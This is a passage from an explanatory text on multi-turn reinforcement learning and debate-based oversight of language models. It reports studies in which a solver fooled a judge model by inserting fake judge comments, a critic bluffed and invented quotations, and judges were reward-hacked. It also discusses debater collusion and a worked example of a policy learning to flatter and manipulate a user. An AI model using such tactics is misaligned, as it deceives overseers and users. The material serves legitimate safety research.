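With a fixed partner, the probability of each reply, p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), stays the same throughout training. If the partner also learns, each of its updates changes that probability. Suppose a model playing a seller learns to claim that another buyer is interested. The bluff works until the model playing the buyer learns to ignore it. Once the seller stops bluffing in response, training no longer rewards the buyer for ignoring such claims, and bluffing works again. The two models could repeat this cycle throughout training without becoming better negotiators.

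The reward curve doesn't show such a loop. If one side's win is the other's loss, a model that plays itself wins about half the time, whether it is improving, staying the same or repeating the loop. Developers therefore also test the current version against earlier and later ones, a practice they call cross-play.

An opponent that also learns keeps the task at a useful level of difficulty. If a policy beats a fixed opponent 95% of the time, it wins all eight rollouts in 66% of groups of eight, and those groups provide no learning signal for GRPO. Against an equally strong opponent, fewer than 1% of groups provide no signal.

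The models also learn different things depending on how their rewards are related. In a zero-sum game, one model gains exactly what the other loses, so neither can earn more by helping the other. If they share a reward, training favors any behavior that raises it, including using a private code or working together to fool the judge. In a negotiation, the rewards partly align, because both sides gain from a deal but compete over its terms.

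### Negotiation bots that drifted away from English

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis et al., 2017) is an early example of combining human data with self-play. Lewis and colleagues collected a large set of negotiations between people and trained models to imitate them. Models that were then trained to get good deals negotiated much better than models that only imitated people, but their language drifted away from English under self-play.

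This happens because the reward depends on the deal, not on whether a person could follow the conversation. Suppose a model that is rewarded for getting three balls happens to write "ball ball ball", and its partner happens to offer three. If the deal earns both models a high reward, the update makes the first more likely to write the phrase and the second more likely to respond by offering three balls, so the phrase serves as a request between these two models but with nobody else.

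Lewis and colleagues left it to future work to make the messages more varied without diverging from human language. Developers can slow the drift with the KL penalty from the first section, which lowers the reward for unusual text, or by training one model at a time against a partner that still writes English. Neither method guarantees that words keep their meanings. Two models could write grammatical sentences and still use "I'd be happy with the hat" as a request for the balls.

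### What models learn from playing games

Board and card games limit this problem because a program applies the rules to each move. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on noughts and crosses, a short negotiation game and Kuhn poker, a tiny version of poker. Each model played both sides of every game, with a prompt telling it which player it was. It wrote out its reasoning before each move. The reward was 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

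Sharing weights saves memory but creates a difficulty with the advantage. Suppose that the first player wins 70% of games and loses the rest. The average reward over both players is always zero, so subtracting it changes nothing. The first player's turns then receive +0.4 on average and the second player's −0.4, however well either of them played. Liu and colleagues instead keep a running average b for each game and each role, and compute

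b ← α·b + (1 − α)·R, A = R − b,

where R is the result of the game, α sets how slowly the average changes, and A is the advantage. In the example, a win is now worth +0.6 to the first player and +1.4 to the second. Without separate averages, the model stopped reasoning. Its written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its score on reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. With them, the score rose from 40% to 47%.

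Liu and colleagues then gave the models eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge, none of which had appeared in training. As a control, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model. The average scores were:

| Model | Before training | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
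| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Playing simple games evidently improved performance on maths problems, but the large gains all came from base models, which haven't yet learned to follow instructions. The Llama model, which was already instruction-tuned, gained 2.0 points, and the DeepSeek model, which had already trained on reasoning, gained 1.4. A base model often performs below its ability until some training gets it to work through problems before answering. Ordinary tuning may therefore provide part of the same benefit as self-play. The game results also suggest this. Self-play raised the 4-billion-parameter model's win rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash over six games from 18.7% to 59.5%, but an instruction-tuned model without self-play won 57.6%.

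Other controls tested whether the opponent had to learn. Training against random moves failed. Training against a fixed Gemini model raised the win rate from 0% to 62.5% but improved reasoning less than self-play, in which the win rate stayed between 50% and 53%. Liu and colleagues attribute the rising win rate to the policy exploiting the fixed opponent's habits, but it could equally mean that the policy was learning to play. The smaller improvement in reasoning is better evidence for their view.

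The researchers used GPT-4.1 to classify the reasoning in 290 games and about 47,000 maths solutions to see what had transferred. Late in training, the model worked through cases one by one in 72% of games and 71% of maths solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of maths solutions, which makes sense because few maths problems call for it. Training on the other two games as well as poker raised the average score only from 43.4 to 44.5.

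### Debate

The rules of a game determine who won, but no such rules exist for most questions that people ask a model, and the person asking may not be able to check the answer. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two models argue about the answer before a judge and training each to win. They hoped that a judge who couldn't solve a problem could still decide between two arguments about it, because it should be harder to tell a convincing lie than to expose one. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of supervising models more capable than their supervisors.

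A long calculation shows why this might work. Suppose one model claims a result from a 1,000-step calculation and the other disputes it. The judge asks both for the value at the halfway point. If they agree, the disputed step is in the second half; otherwise it is in the first. After ten such questions only one step is left, and the judge can check it without redoing the rest. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) studies how many bits of a transcript a judge must inspect to decide correctly, and argues that even complex tasks need very little human judgement.

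Such results assume that both debaters play perfectly, and arguments in ordinary language don't divide into parts so neatly. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes a known weakness, the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater can break a claim into parts so that the flaw ends up in one that is easy to write and very hard to refute. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether training produces honest arguments.

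### Anthropic's experiment of 2023

Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, used questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test based on long passages. Each question had two answers. A debater based on Claude 2 read the passage and wrote one argument for each answer. The judge, also based on Claude 2, saw the question and the arguments but not the passage. The debater could quote from the passage, and software marked which quotations were genuine.

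The judge gives each answer a score called a logit, and the difference between the two logits determines how confident it is. With ℓ for the logit, the rewards were

reward for the argument for A = ℓ_A − ℓ_B, reward for the argument for B = ℓ_B − ℓ_A.

If the judge gave answer A a probability of 80%, the argument for A received a reward of about +1.4 and the argument for B about −1.4. Correctness was not part of the debater's reward, but the judge was trained at the same time to predict the right answers.

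Over 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, a gain of about 23 questions. A second judge, which trained on the same questions as the first but never saw any arguments, stayed at about 67%. The arguments were therefore useful, and the first judge became better at using them.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement in judges' accuracy came from training the debater. Judges weren't noticeably more accurate when both debaters were stronger, and their accuracy depended heavily on whether the better debater was defending the right answer. That is a problem for oversight, because being right should help a debater more than being skilled does.

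Each debater in the experiment also wrote only an opening statement, without seeing the other's, so this was single-response training with a reward that depended on an opponent. Earlier attempts at Anthropic had failed because the models didn't engage with their opponents and couldn't stay coherent over several rounds. Radhakrishnan listed human judges as a next step.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters over several turns on the same kind of question. They used a variant of DPO and trained a separate judge model to give well-calibrated verdicts. They compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer without an opponent. Michael reported in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that debate was the only arrangement in which stronger debaters made the judge significantly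 more accurate.

### Google DeepMind's experiment of 2026

In these experiments, the debaters knew more than the judge only because they could read the passage, and they had to defend assigned answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) instead let the model choose its own answer and trained it under a weaker judge that saw the same problem. RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) means training on a model's verdicts instead of people's.

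The policy was a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. The tasks were competition maths problems with known answers. The researchers used these answers to measure progress but hid them from the judge. A round of debate went as follows:

1. The solver thinks privately and writes a solution.
2. The critic reads it, thinks privately and writes a short critique.
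3. The judge reads both and decides whether the final answer is correct.
4. The software repeats step 3 eight times. The solver's reward, r, is the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − r.

If six of eight verdicts favour the solver, it receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. The solver and critic share one set of weights. To assign credit, the software picks one turn at random, has the policy write several versions of it, and completes the debate from each. REFUEL, described in the section on credit assignment, similarly returns to a random turn.

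The researchers compared this with a solver that faced the judge alone, and with one that trained on the true answers:

| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Fell |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% | Stayed about the same |
| True answers | 77.3% | Stayed about the same |

Training on the judge's verdicts reached 72.6% without a critic and 74.7% with one, while training on true answers reached 77.3%. The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap, or about two percentage points. These figures come from three runs without a critic, four with one and only one with true answers. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate reached the higher peak, but they admit this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

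The researchers consider it more important that, with a critic, the solver's accuracy didn't fall afterwards. Without one, its reward kept rising while its accuracy declined. A developer who doesn't have the true answers sees only the reward, and so can't tell when to stop training.

In the transcripts from training without a critic, the solver fooled the judge by inserting comments that pretended to come from the judge or the critic. It did this in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. It also used authoritative language and declared problems to be flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With a critic, these tricks didn't dominate, though the solver still skipped steps and occasionally called a problem flawed.

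Cross-play showed no sign of the loop in the bluffing seller example. The critic improved for roughly the first quarter of training. The solver improved until about 40% of the way through, when accuracy also levelled off, and win rates were fairly steady after that.

### Why a dishonest critic can still help

The critic didn't learn to be honest. In one version, it was instructed to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but agreeing lowered its reward, and by the end it rarely agreed. It pointed out real gaps, quibbled over the wording of the problem, and wrote in bold. Brown-Cohen and Kenton's blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which shares the paper's title, describes the critic demanding in capital letters that the judge reject a solution for its "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw".

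They mostly don't mind if the critic lies. Once the model is in use, they keep only the solver's first message, so the critic matters only for its effect on the solver. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues one side as strongly as possible.

Suppose a judge working alone accepts 90% of correct solutions and 70% of wrong ones. Being right then raises the solver's expected reward by 0.2. If an aggressive critic lowers these rates to 60% and 20%, the judge rejects many more correct solutions, but the solver has more reason to get the answer right, because doing so now raises its expected reward by 0.4. If the critic goes further and the judge accepts only 3% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones, the difference falls to 0.01 and the solver learns almost nothing.

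Something like the last case happened in preliminary runs. The judge was biased towards long text, so the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. The solver's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalising longer ones. They think that a critic will hack the judge unless developers restrict it. The drawback of the limit is that some real errors take more than 150 words to explain.

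A second group working at about the same time also let the solver choose its answer and had a critic attack it. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the judge got worse during training. A key difference from their own experiment, they say, is that the other group's model could already solve most of its problems before training. They think this is why that group restricted the length of the model's reasoning. Both results fit the invented example, in which the solver improves even though the judge makes more mistakes about correct solutions.

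### More turns, and learning critics

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether a longer debate helps by adding a rebuttal, a turn in which the solver answers the critique. The rebuttal brought no advantage with the ordinary judge. They then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. With this judge, training with a rebuttal clearly worked best and training the solver alone clearly worked worst. Training with the weakened judge and a rebuttal produced a solver almost as accurate as training with the ordinary judge and a critique alone.

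In the debates with the weak judge, the critic made up quotations and claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the solver replied in capital letters with accusations of its own. Even so, the judge focused more on the mathematics when it read a rebuttal.

Evidence conflicts on whether the critic needs to be trained. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, a fixed critic did no better than having none, and sometimes worse. But they also cite an experiment that imitated training by generating many critiques and choosing the most convincing one. In that experiment, having a critic improved the solver's accuracy, but optimising the critic added little.

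Another test suggests that debate fell short of the accuracy achieved with true answers because knowing the correct verdict wasn't enough to persuade this judge. The researchers trained a critic on its own, with fixed solutions and the correct verdicts. It learned to judge solutions correctly when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict.

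With debate, the solver also takes longer to reach its best accuracy, because half of each batch trains the critic and the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable. Giving each role its own weights would double the memory the weights need and add to the scheduling problems of running two models.

Guan and Hou report a clear failure with a more elaborate game. One model, the prover, splits a claim into smaller claims. Another, the estimator, estimates how likely each one is to be true, and the prover then chooses one to examine further. The prover gains if it finds a claim the estimator has misjudged. In theory this protects against obfuscated arguments, but the models either exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into exchanges that carried no information.

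Guan and Hou conclude that a game can reward honesty at its equilibrium without training reaching that equilibrium. This is right in principle, but their experiment is weak evidence that such games fail in general. They used models with 1 billion parameters and trained for at most 100 rounds, updating the prover every fifth round, so the prover was updated at most 20 times.

### Who should judge?

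All of these training runs used a model as the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect this to continue because a single attempt at a task can now be millions of tokens long. A person would need about 52 hours to read a million tokens at the reading speed assumed earlier for raters. They propose that current models judge the training of the next ones, while people write the rules of the debate, audit the results and improve the procedure.

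The objection to this plan is that the judge's errors limit what training can achieve. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school maths problems with a fixed judge and no critic. Across 12 combinations of policy and judge, average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points. In one combination, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. Late in training, the best judge in the main experiments still accepted about half of the wrong answers, and the other judges accepted 76% to 99% of them.

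A critic can reduce such errors only if it knows something that the judge doesn't. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate without training. Kenton and colleagues summarise it as finding that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. They also cite work on four oversight games, in all of which supervision succeeded less often as the supervised model grew stronger. Debate did best when the gap in ability was the same.

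Audits by people help if the auditors can recognise a bad verdict. Suppose the judge is wrong in 2% of debates and people check 100 of them. They have an 87% chance of finding at least one error if they recognise every error they see, but only a 39% chance if they recognise one in four. In maths, auditors can compare verdicts with known answers, but when they check a verdict on a research plan or a piece of advice, they may be persuaded by the same arguments as the judge.

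Opposed rewards also don't fully rule out collusion. Within a single debate, a critic that stays silent loses reward, so training discourages any agreement between the two roles. But Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that the verdicts are reliable only if both models try as hard as they can to win. Models that already had other aims could cooperate to fool the judge, so Brown-Cohen and Kenton's plan depends on starting with models that don't collude.

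### Human judges

People might be better judges than models, at least for short debates. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. In each debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 wrote three messages each, with up to 100 words per message. Participants chose between two statements before and after reading the debate. By design, about half of them began with a false belief about the general topic.

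Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Talking with a single model that argued for one of the statements changed accuracy from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be chance. Model judges gave mixed results. When not told what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not statistically significant.

The human result is encouraging but weaker than it seems. Guessing would give 50%, so people who started at 41.3% would have improved even if the debate had only confused them into guessing. The percentages match 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people, so the final accuracy of 57.6% has a standard error of about 5 points and is only 1.5 standard errors above guessing. The difference in final accuracy between debate and the single adviser could also be due to chance. Combining several people's judgements,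 weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%.

Carro and colleagues also instructed their debaters without training them. DeepMind's critic learned to bluff and quibble through reinforcement learning because those tactics worked on a model, and different tactics may work on people. None of these studies tested trained debaters on human judges. Such a test would take far less human time than training with people does. A debate as short as this study's takes about two and a half minutes to read, so 1,000 verdicts would take about 42 hours of reading.

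## How much has optimising over whole conversations improved on single-response tuning?

Training on whole conversations has produced models that converse better than the ones they started from. It is less clear whether this training works better than single-response tuning, because researchers have rarely trained the same model both ways and had people talk with both versions.

A fair comparison would train two copies of the same model on the same tasks. A judge would score each reply as it appears for one copy, and the finished conversation for the other. Both scores should measure the same qualities. If only the conversation score includes politeness, for example, the second copy may become more polite for reasons unrelated to planning ahead.

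Both copies should also get the same amount of training computation. A conversation with eight turns from the policy requires generating at least eight times as much text as a single reply, so the first copy should train on about eight times as many replies. Finally, people should hold whole conversations with each copy. If that is too expensive, the test should at least use a simulated user and a judge that were not used to train either copy.

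Each of the main studies meets part of this standard. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) trained some assistants on single responses and others on whole conversations, but tested only a version trained to look ahead with people. In *ResidencyRL*, Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) had clinicians compare a medical assistant with the model it started from. In *Multi-Turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a maths model both ways, but the only feedback it received from its partner was that an answer was wrong.

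| Study | Single-response version for comparison? | Partner in the test | Judge in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTPO | Yes | Simulated student | The model that labelled the training data |
| REFUEL | Yes | Simulated user | GPT-4 |
| Wu and colleagues, comparison of rewards | Yes | Simulated user | Text similarity and a language model |
| Wu and colleagues, human study | No | 201 people | The same people |
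| Liévin and colleagues, clinicians' test | No | Simulated patients | Clinicians |
| Liu, Song and colleagues | Yes | A fixed message | Known answers |

Training on whole conversations beat single-response tuning in the first two rows, by a wide margin for MTPO's larger teaching model and by about 2.5 percentage points for REFUEL. No row compares the two approaches with human partners. Cursor's A/B tests involved real users, but they compared Composer before and after training on live use.

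### Requests that arrive in pieces

One argument for such training is that models handle a conversation worse than a single complete request. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference by splitting ordinary test questions into pieces. In one maths problem, Josh buys a house for $80,000, spends $50,000 on repairs and raises its value by 150%. In the split version, the user first asks how much profit Josh made, then gives the price, the repair cost and the increase in value in separate messages.

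A small language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. The assistant could try to answer at every turn, and only its best attempt counted, which gave it an advantage over a model with a single attempt. The control put all the pieces into one message as a list. The experiment covered 15 models and six kinds of task, with each test repeated ten times, for more than 200,000 conversations in total.

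Scores were 39% lower on average when the request arrived in pieces. With the list, models kept 95% of their original score, so rewording the request explains little of the drop. GPT-4.1, for example, had these scores out of 100:

| Task | Original request | List in one message | One piece per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
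| School maths | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |

The models could often still solve the split tasks, but much less reliably. Laban and colleagues compared the 90th and 10th percentiles of each model's ten scores on an instruction. Splitting the request lowered the 90th percentile by 16% on average and more than doubled the gap between the two percentiles, to about 50 points. Setting the temperature to zero removes nearly all the randomness from a model's choice of words, but it still left a gap of about 30 points, because a small difference in an early reply leads to larger ones later.

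The models tended to answer too early, fill in missing details with guesses, and then build on the wrong answer as new details arrived. The two reasoning models did no better, perhaps because their longer replies contained more guesses. Splitting a request into just two messages was enough to cause the problem. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* describes a related effect, in which models make more mistakes when their own earlier mistakes are in the context. Larger models still show this effect, but letting a model reason first reduces it.

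The same team later tested models from GPT-5 onward and found that the average drop had shrunk from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* (February 2026). On Python tasks, some models lost only 10% to 20%.

Models may not need a reward for the whole conversation to do better when a request is spread over several messages. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the drop in performance to miscommunication between user and model, not a lack of ability. They reduced the drop significantly by adding a component that rewrites the user's messages as explicit instructions. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a training method that closes much of the gap. The model learns by imitation to wait for all the details, then answer as it would have if the whole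 request had come in one message.

Waiting works in this test because the simulated user reveals the next piece whatever the assistant writes. A real user may never mention an important detail unless asked. Rewarding the whole conversation should be more useful in that case, because the policy has to learn which questions to ask.

### CollabLLM

Wu and colleagues trained assistants to ask such questions by scoring each candidate reply on a simulation of the next few turns. If h is the conversation so far, m a candidate reply and f a simulated continuation, the reply's reward is

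MR(m | h) = E[ R(h, m, f) ],

where E is the average over possible continuations and R is the score of the resulting conversation. R is the sum of a measure of task success and a language model's rating of the interaction, minus a penalty of up to 1 for the amount of text the user has to read and write.

Simulating every conversation to its end would take a lot of compute, so the researchers looked only one, two or three turns ahead. With no turns ahead, the same formula rewards only the immediate reply, which gives a single-response baseline. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and used GPT-4o-mini to simulate the user.

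On a document-writing task, the versions that looked ahead wrote documents closer to the target text, used fewer tokens and scored higher on interactivity than those that didn't. The comparison is nearly fair because the reward measured the same things in each version. But looking ahead takes extra computation for every candidate reply, and the test used the same simulator as the training.

In one coding example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies the code immediately, but the code also converts the text to lower case and removes common words, which the user hadn't requested. The other reply first asks what the user needs. A judge that rated immediate helpfulness scored the code higher, while the reward that took into account the next two or three turns scored the questions much higher.

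Wu and colleagues also compared the trained assistants with the untrained model and with the same model under instructions to ask clarifying questions. The figures for training are for the version that kept generating new conversations as it learned with DPO:

| Measure | Untrained | Instructed to ask questions | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the target document (BLEU, 0 to 100) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
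| Coding problems solved | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Maths problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

The paper's abstract reports an 18.5% improvement in task performance, which is the average relative gain over the instructed model. The absolute gains are 1.8, 2.0 and 4.0 points. If the maths test used all 200 problems in the dataset, the 4.0-point gain comes from solving 33 of them instead of 25.

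In the human study, 201 Mechanical Turk workers each wrote a blog post, story or personal statement with one of the three assistants, in a conversation of at least eight turns. Those who used the trained assistant finished 10.4% faster than those with the untrained model and 15.6% faster than those with the instructed one, and rated their documents 8.5 out of 10 on average.

The abstract also reports a 17.6% increase in user satisfaction. This seems to be the difference in the share of people who rated their document 9 or higher, which was 56.9% with the trained assistant and 39.3% with the untrained model. These percentages match 33 of 58 people and 24 of 61, so the difference is about twice its standard error. The difference was somewhat clearer in ratings of the assistant itself, where 63.8% of people found the trained one highly engaging, compared with 42.6% for the untrained one.

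People evidently liked the trained assistant, and unlike most studies of such training, this one had them hold whole conversations with it. But no participants used the version trained on immediate rewards, so the gains could come from any part of the training. Wu and colleagues had already trained that version and paid $10 per conversation, so adding a fourth group of 60 people to test it would have cost about $600.

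The assistant also learned to ask too often. After training on coding tasks, it directly answered only 72% of the unambiguous questions in a different dataset, down from 90%, though it also asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%. One participant in the human study complained that it asked for information they had already given.

### ResidencyRL

In a medical consultation, the patient may hold back the fact that decides the diagnosis. Liévin and colleagues trained Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash on about 57,000 simulated cases, with the same kind of model playing the patients. Each consultation could have up to 60 messages and eight tool calls, which the trained model used to submit a diagnosis, a treatment plan and notes.

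One simulated patient is a 33-year-old woman whose lips are swollen because of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug she began taking two weeks earlier. If the agent asks about her medication, she mentions a blood pressure pill but names it only if asked. During training, the agent asked for the name, identified the drug as the cause and referred her to emergency care.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored each finished consultation. With every component on a scale from 0 to 1, the positive part of the reward was

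R = 3 · [ 3/9 · management + 2/9 · diagnosis + 1/9 · (communication + documentation + history-taking + style) ].

The software then subtracted up to 3 points for dangerous mistakes, faulty tool calls and consultations that ran past 30 turns. Suppose learning the drug's name raises the management score from 0.5 to 1 and the diagnosis score from 0.25 to 1. The reward rises by 3 · (3/9 · 0.5 + 2/9 · 0.75) = 1, a third of the maximum. GRPO credits this increase to every turn in the consultation, including the question about the name.

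The researchers tested the agent on 200 new cases with patients who concealed symptoms, resisted advice or tried to manipulate the agent. The share of cases with a good diagnosis rose from 81.0% to 88.0%, and the share in which the agent missed a warning sign fell from 45.5% to 31.5%. On ordinary cases, good diagnoses rose less, from 86.4% to 88.4%.

These gains are weaker evidence than they appear because the confidence intervals for 81.0% and 88.0% overlap, and the tests used the same scoring system as the training. Liévin and colleagues say the results mainly confirm that the agent learned to optimise its reward. They also found that their automatic scoring was biased towards the trained model.

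The clinicians' test is more independent. Doctors compared 97 pairs of consultations without knowing which model had conducted which. Both models ran inside software that experts had already tuned for the original model. The doctors preferred the trained model in 87.6% of cases and the original in 10.3%. Their preference was strongest for how complete the questioning was, at 90.7%, and weaker for the diagnosis, at 66.0%. Most comparisons of the treatment plan's safety were ties.

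The baseline in all of these tests was Gemini 3.5 Flash before the medical training. The clinicians' preference is therefore good evidence that the training improved the simulated consultations, but it doesn't show that the reward had to cover the whole consultation. The reward directly favoured questions about lifestyle, medication and exposures, many of which the original model skipped. A judge could have rewarded those questions one reply at a time.

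An outside test called CRAFT-MD helps to separate medical reasoning from skill in conversation. It presents the same cases either as a complete written description or through a simulated patient whom the model has to question. The share of correct diagnoses, when the model had to write its own instead of choosing from a list, was:

| Source of the information | Original model | Trained model | Gain |
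|---|---|---|---|
| Complete description | 81.3% | 84.5% | 3.2 points |
| Conversation with a simulated patient | 58.1% | 62.8% | 4.7 points |
| Difference | 23.2 points | 21.7 points | |

The original model scored 23.2 points lower when it had to ask for the information, and training narrowed that gap by only 1.5 points. About two thirds of the improvement in conversation also appeared when the model didn't need to ask for anything. On AgentClinic, another outside test, diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.2 points on one set of cases and 6.5 on another, but neither gain was statistically significant. The doctors clearly liked the more thorough questioning, but there is less evidence that it led to better diagnoses.

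### Trying a maths problem again

Liu, Song and colleagues found no benefit from multi-turn training in a comparison that was fairer in some ways. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In single-turn training the model had one attempt at each problem, while in multi-turn training a wrong answer was followed by a fixed message saying that the answer was incorrect or in the wrong format and that the model should try again.

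They tried three ways to reward the multi-turn version. One rewarded every attempt in a conversation that ended with the right answer, including the wrong attempts. Another rewarded only the last attempt. The third rewarded every attempt but reduced the reward for slow success, to

1 / log₂(t + 1),

where t is the number of attempts. Success is worth 1 on the first attempt, 0.63 on the second and 0.5 on the third.

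When the models could make up to eight attempts with feedback, those trained with multiple turns did no better than those trained with one. When they had to answer without feedback, the multi-turn versions did worse, though the gap was smaller with the declining reward. This would be expected if training teaches the model that a wrong first answer carries little penalty. Earlier researchers reported gains from similar feedback, but they tested the multi-turn model with feedback and the single-turn model without it.

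The study is limited to one small model and one dataset. In the test without feedback, a problem counted as solved if any of eight separate attempts was correct. But the temperature was set to zero, so the eight attempts should have been nearly identical. That test therefore mostly measured whether the first answer was correct, while the test with feedback allowed real second attempts. This flaw doesn't strengthen the case for multi-turn training, which showed no clear advantage even with feedback.

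The likely reason is that the feedback contained little information. If a model considers four answers equally likely, learning that one is wrong raises its chance of getting the next one right from 25% to 33%. By contrast, in the example of the request with two readings, the user's answer raised the chance of success from 60% to 95%.

Liu, Song and colleagues make a similar distinction with entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Let X be the correct answer, R the model's last attempt, F the feedback on it and E everything earlier in the conversation. They call a task complete-information if

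H(X | R, F) ≈ H(X | R, F, E),

which means that the earlier conversation hardly reduces the uncertainty that remains. In an incomplete-information task, the left side should be much larger than the right. (The paper prints this second relation the wrong way round, since extra information can't increase uncertainty on average.)

They argue that most multi-turn tasks are of the complete kind, but their experiment doesn't test this. Laban and colleagues also used school maths problems from GSM8K, but split them into pieces, so the user held facts that the model needed. The same problem can therefore be complete or incomplete, depending on who has the information.

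### When should the reward cover the whole conversation?

Rewarding the whole conversation makes a difference only if some replies improve the rest of the conversation enough to outweigh being worse in the moment, and if raters who judge single replies don't foresee that improvement.

This can happen when the partner has information that the policy lacks, as in the medical cases. The value of a question depends on how often the answer matters. Suppose that asking for the name of a drug matters for 10% of patients and raises their chance of the right treatment from 20% to 90%. If the right treatment scores 1 and we subtract 0.02 from every patient's score for the time and trouble of the question, asking raises the average score by 0.1 × 0.7 − 0.02 = 0.05.

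A gain that small is hard to learn from final rewards. If conversation scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, as in the earlier example with human partners, the gain reaches twice its standard error only after about 800 conversations with the question and 800 without. In the ambiguous-request example, where asking was worth 0.25 more than guessing, it took 32 of each.

Rewarding valuable questions directly, as the history-taking score in ResidencyRL does, can therefore be quicker. But it also rewards the policy for asking when the answer doesn't matter. Liévin and colleagues report that without a penalty for long consultations, their agent worked through exhaustive lists of symptoms.

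The two rewards can also favour different turns when a mistake causes problems later in the conversation. The models that received requests in pieces often answered too early and then relied on their guesses. A rater who sees only the early answer may well approve of it, as the helpfulness judge did with the premature code. REFUEL's advantage also appeared mainly in the last turns of a conversation.

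Finally, the partner may change during the conversation. A student who has worked out one step can follow the next, and a customer who has answered five questions may not have the patience for a sixth. Whether a turn is good then depends on how the policy's earlier turns affected the partner. MTPO's teaching task has this structure, but its students are simulated, so it can't show whether a person would have learned more. Finding that out would require testing what people can do on their own after the conversation.

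## What harmful behaviour can optimising over a conversation teach?

When the reward arrives at the end of a conversation, a policy can earn it by changing the user's beliefs, mood or trust in the assistant. These all affect the final rating, so they are in effect part of the state, even though the policy sees only the text. A good explanation changes them in a way that helps the user, but flattery or misleading advice can raise the rating just as much.

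### Preparing the ground for a later rating

In a hypothetical example, a user is considering putting their savings into a friend's restaurant. The policy has two turns. In the first, it can either set out the risks or remark that cautious people miss the best opportunities. In the second, it advises for or against investing, and the user then decides whether to give a thumbs-up.

| First turn | Score from a rater who sees only that turn | Chance of a thumbs-up if the policy then advises against investing | Chance of a thumbs-up if it then advises investing |
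|---|---|---|---|
| Set out the risks | 0.8 | 60% | 50% |
| Praise boldness | 0.5 | 20% | 90% |

If single-response tuning rewards the first turn with the rater's score and the second with the user's thumbs-up, the policy learns to set out the risks and then advise against investing. If the final thumbs-up is the only reward, it learns to praise boldness and then recommend the investment. Neither change raises the thumbs-up rate by itself, since praising boldness and then advising caution gets a thumbs-up 20% of the time, and setting out the risks and then recommending the investment gets one 50% of the time.

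Single-response tuning can also teach flattery. Some users are already convinced that an investment is good, and recommending it to them earns a thumbs-up 90% of the time. But single-response tuning doesn't reward the policy for first convincing the other users.

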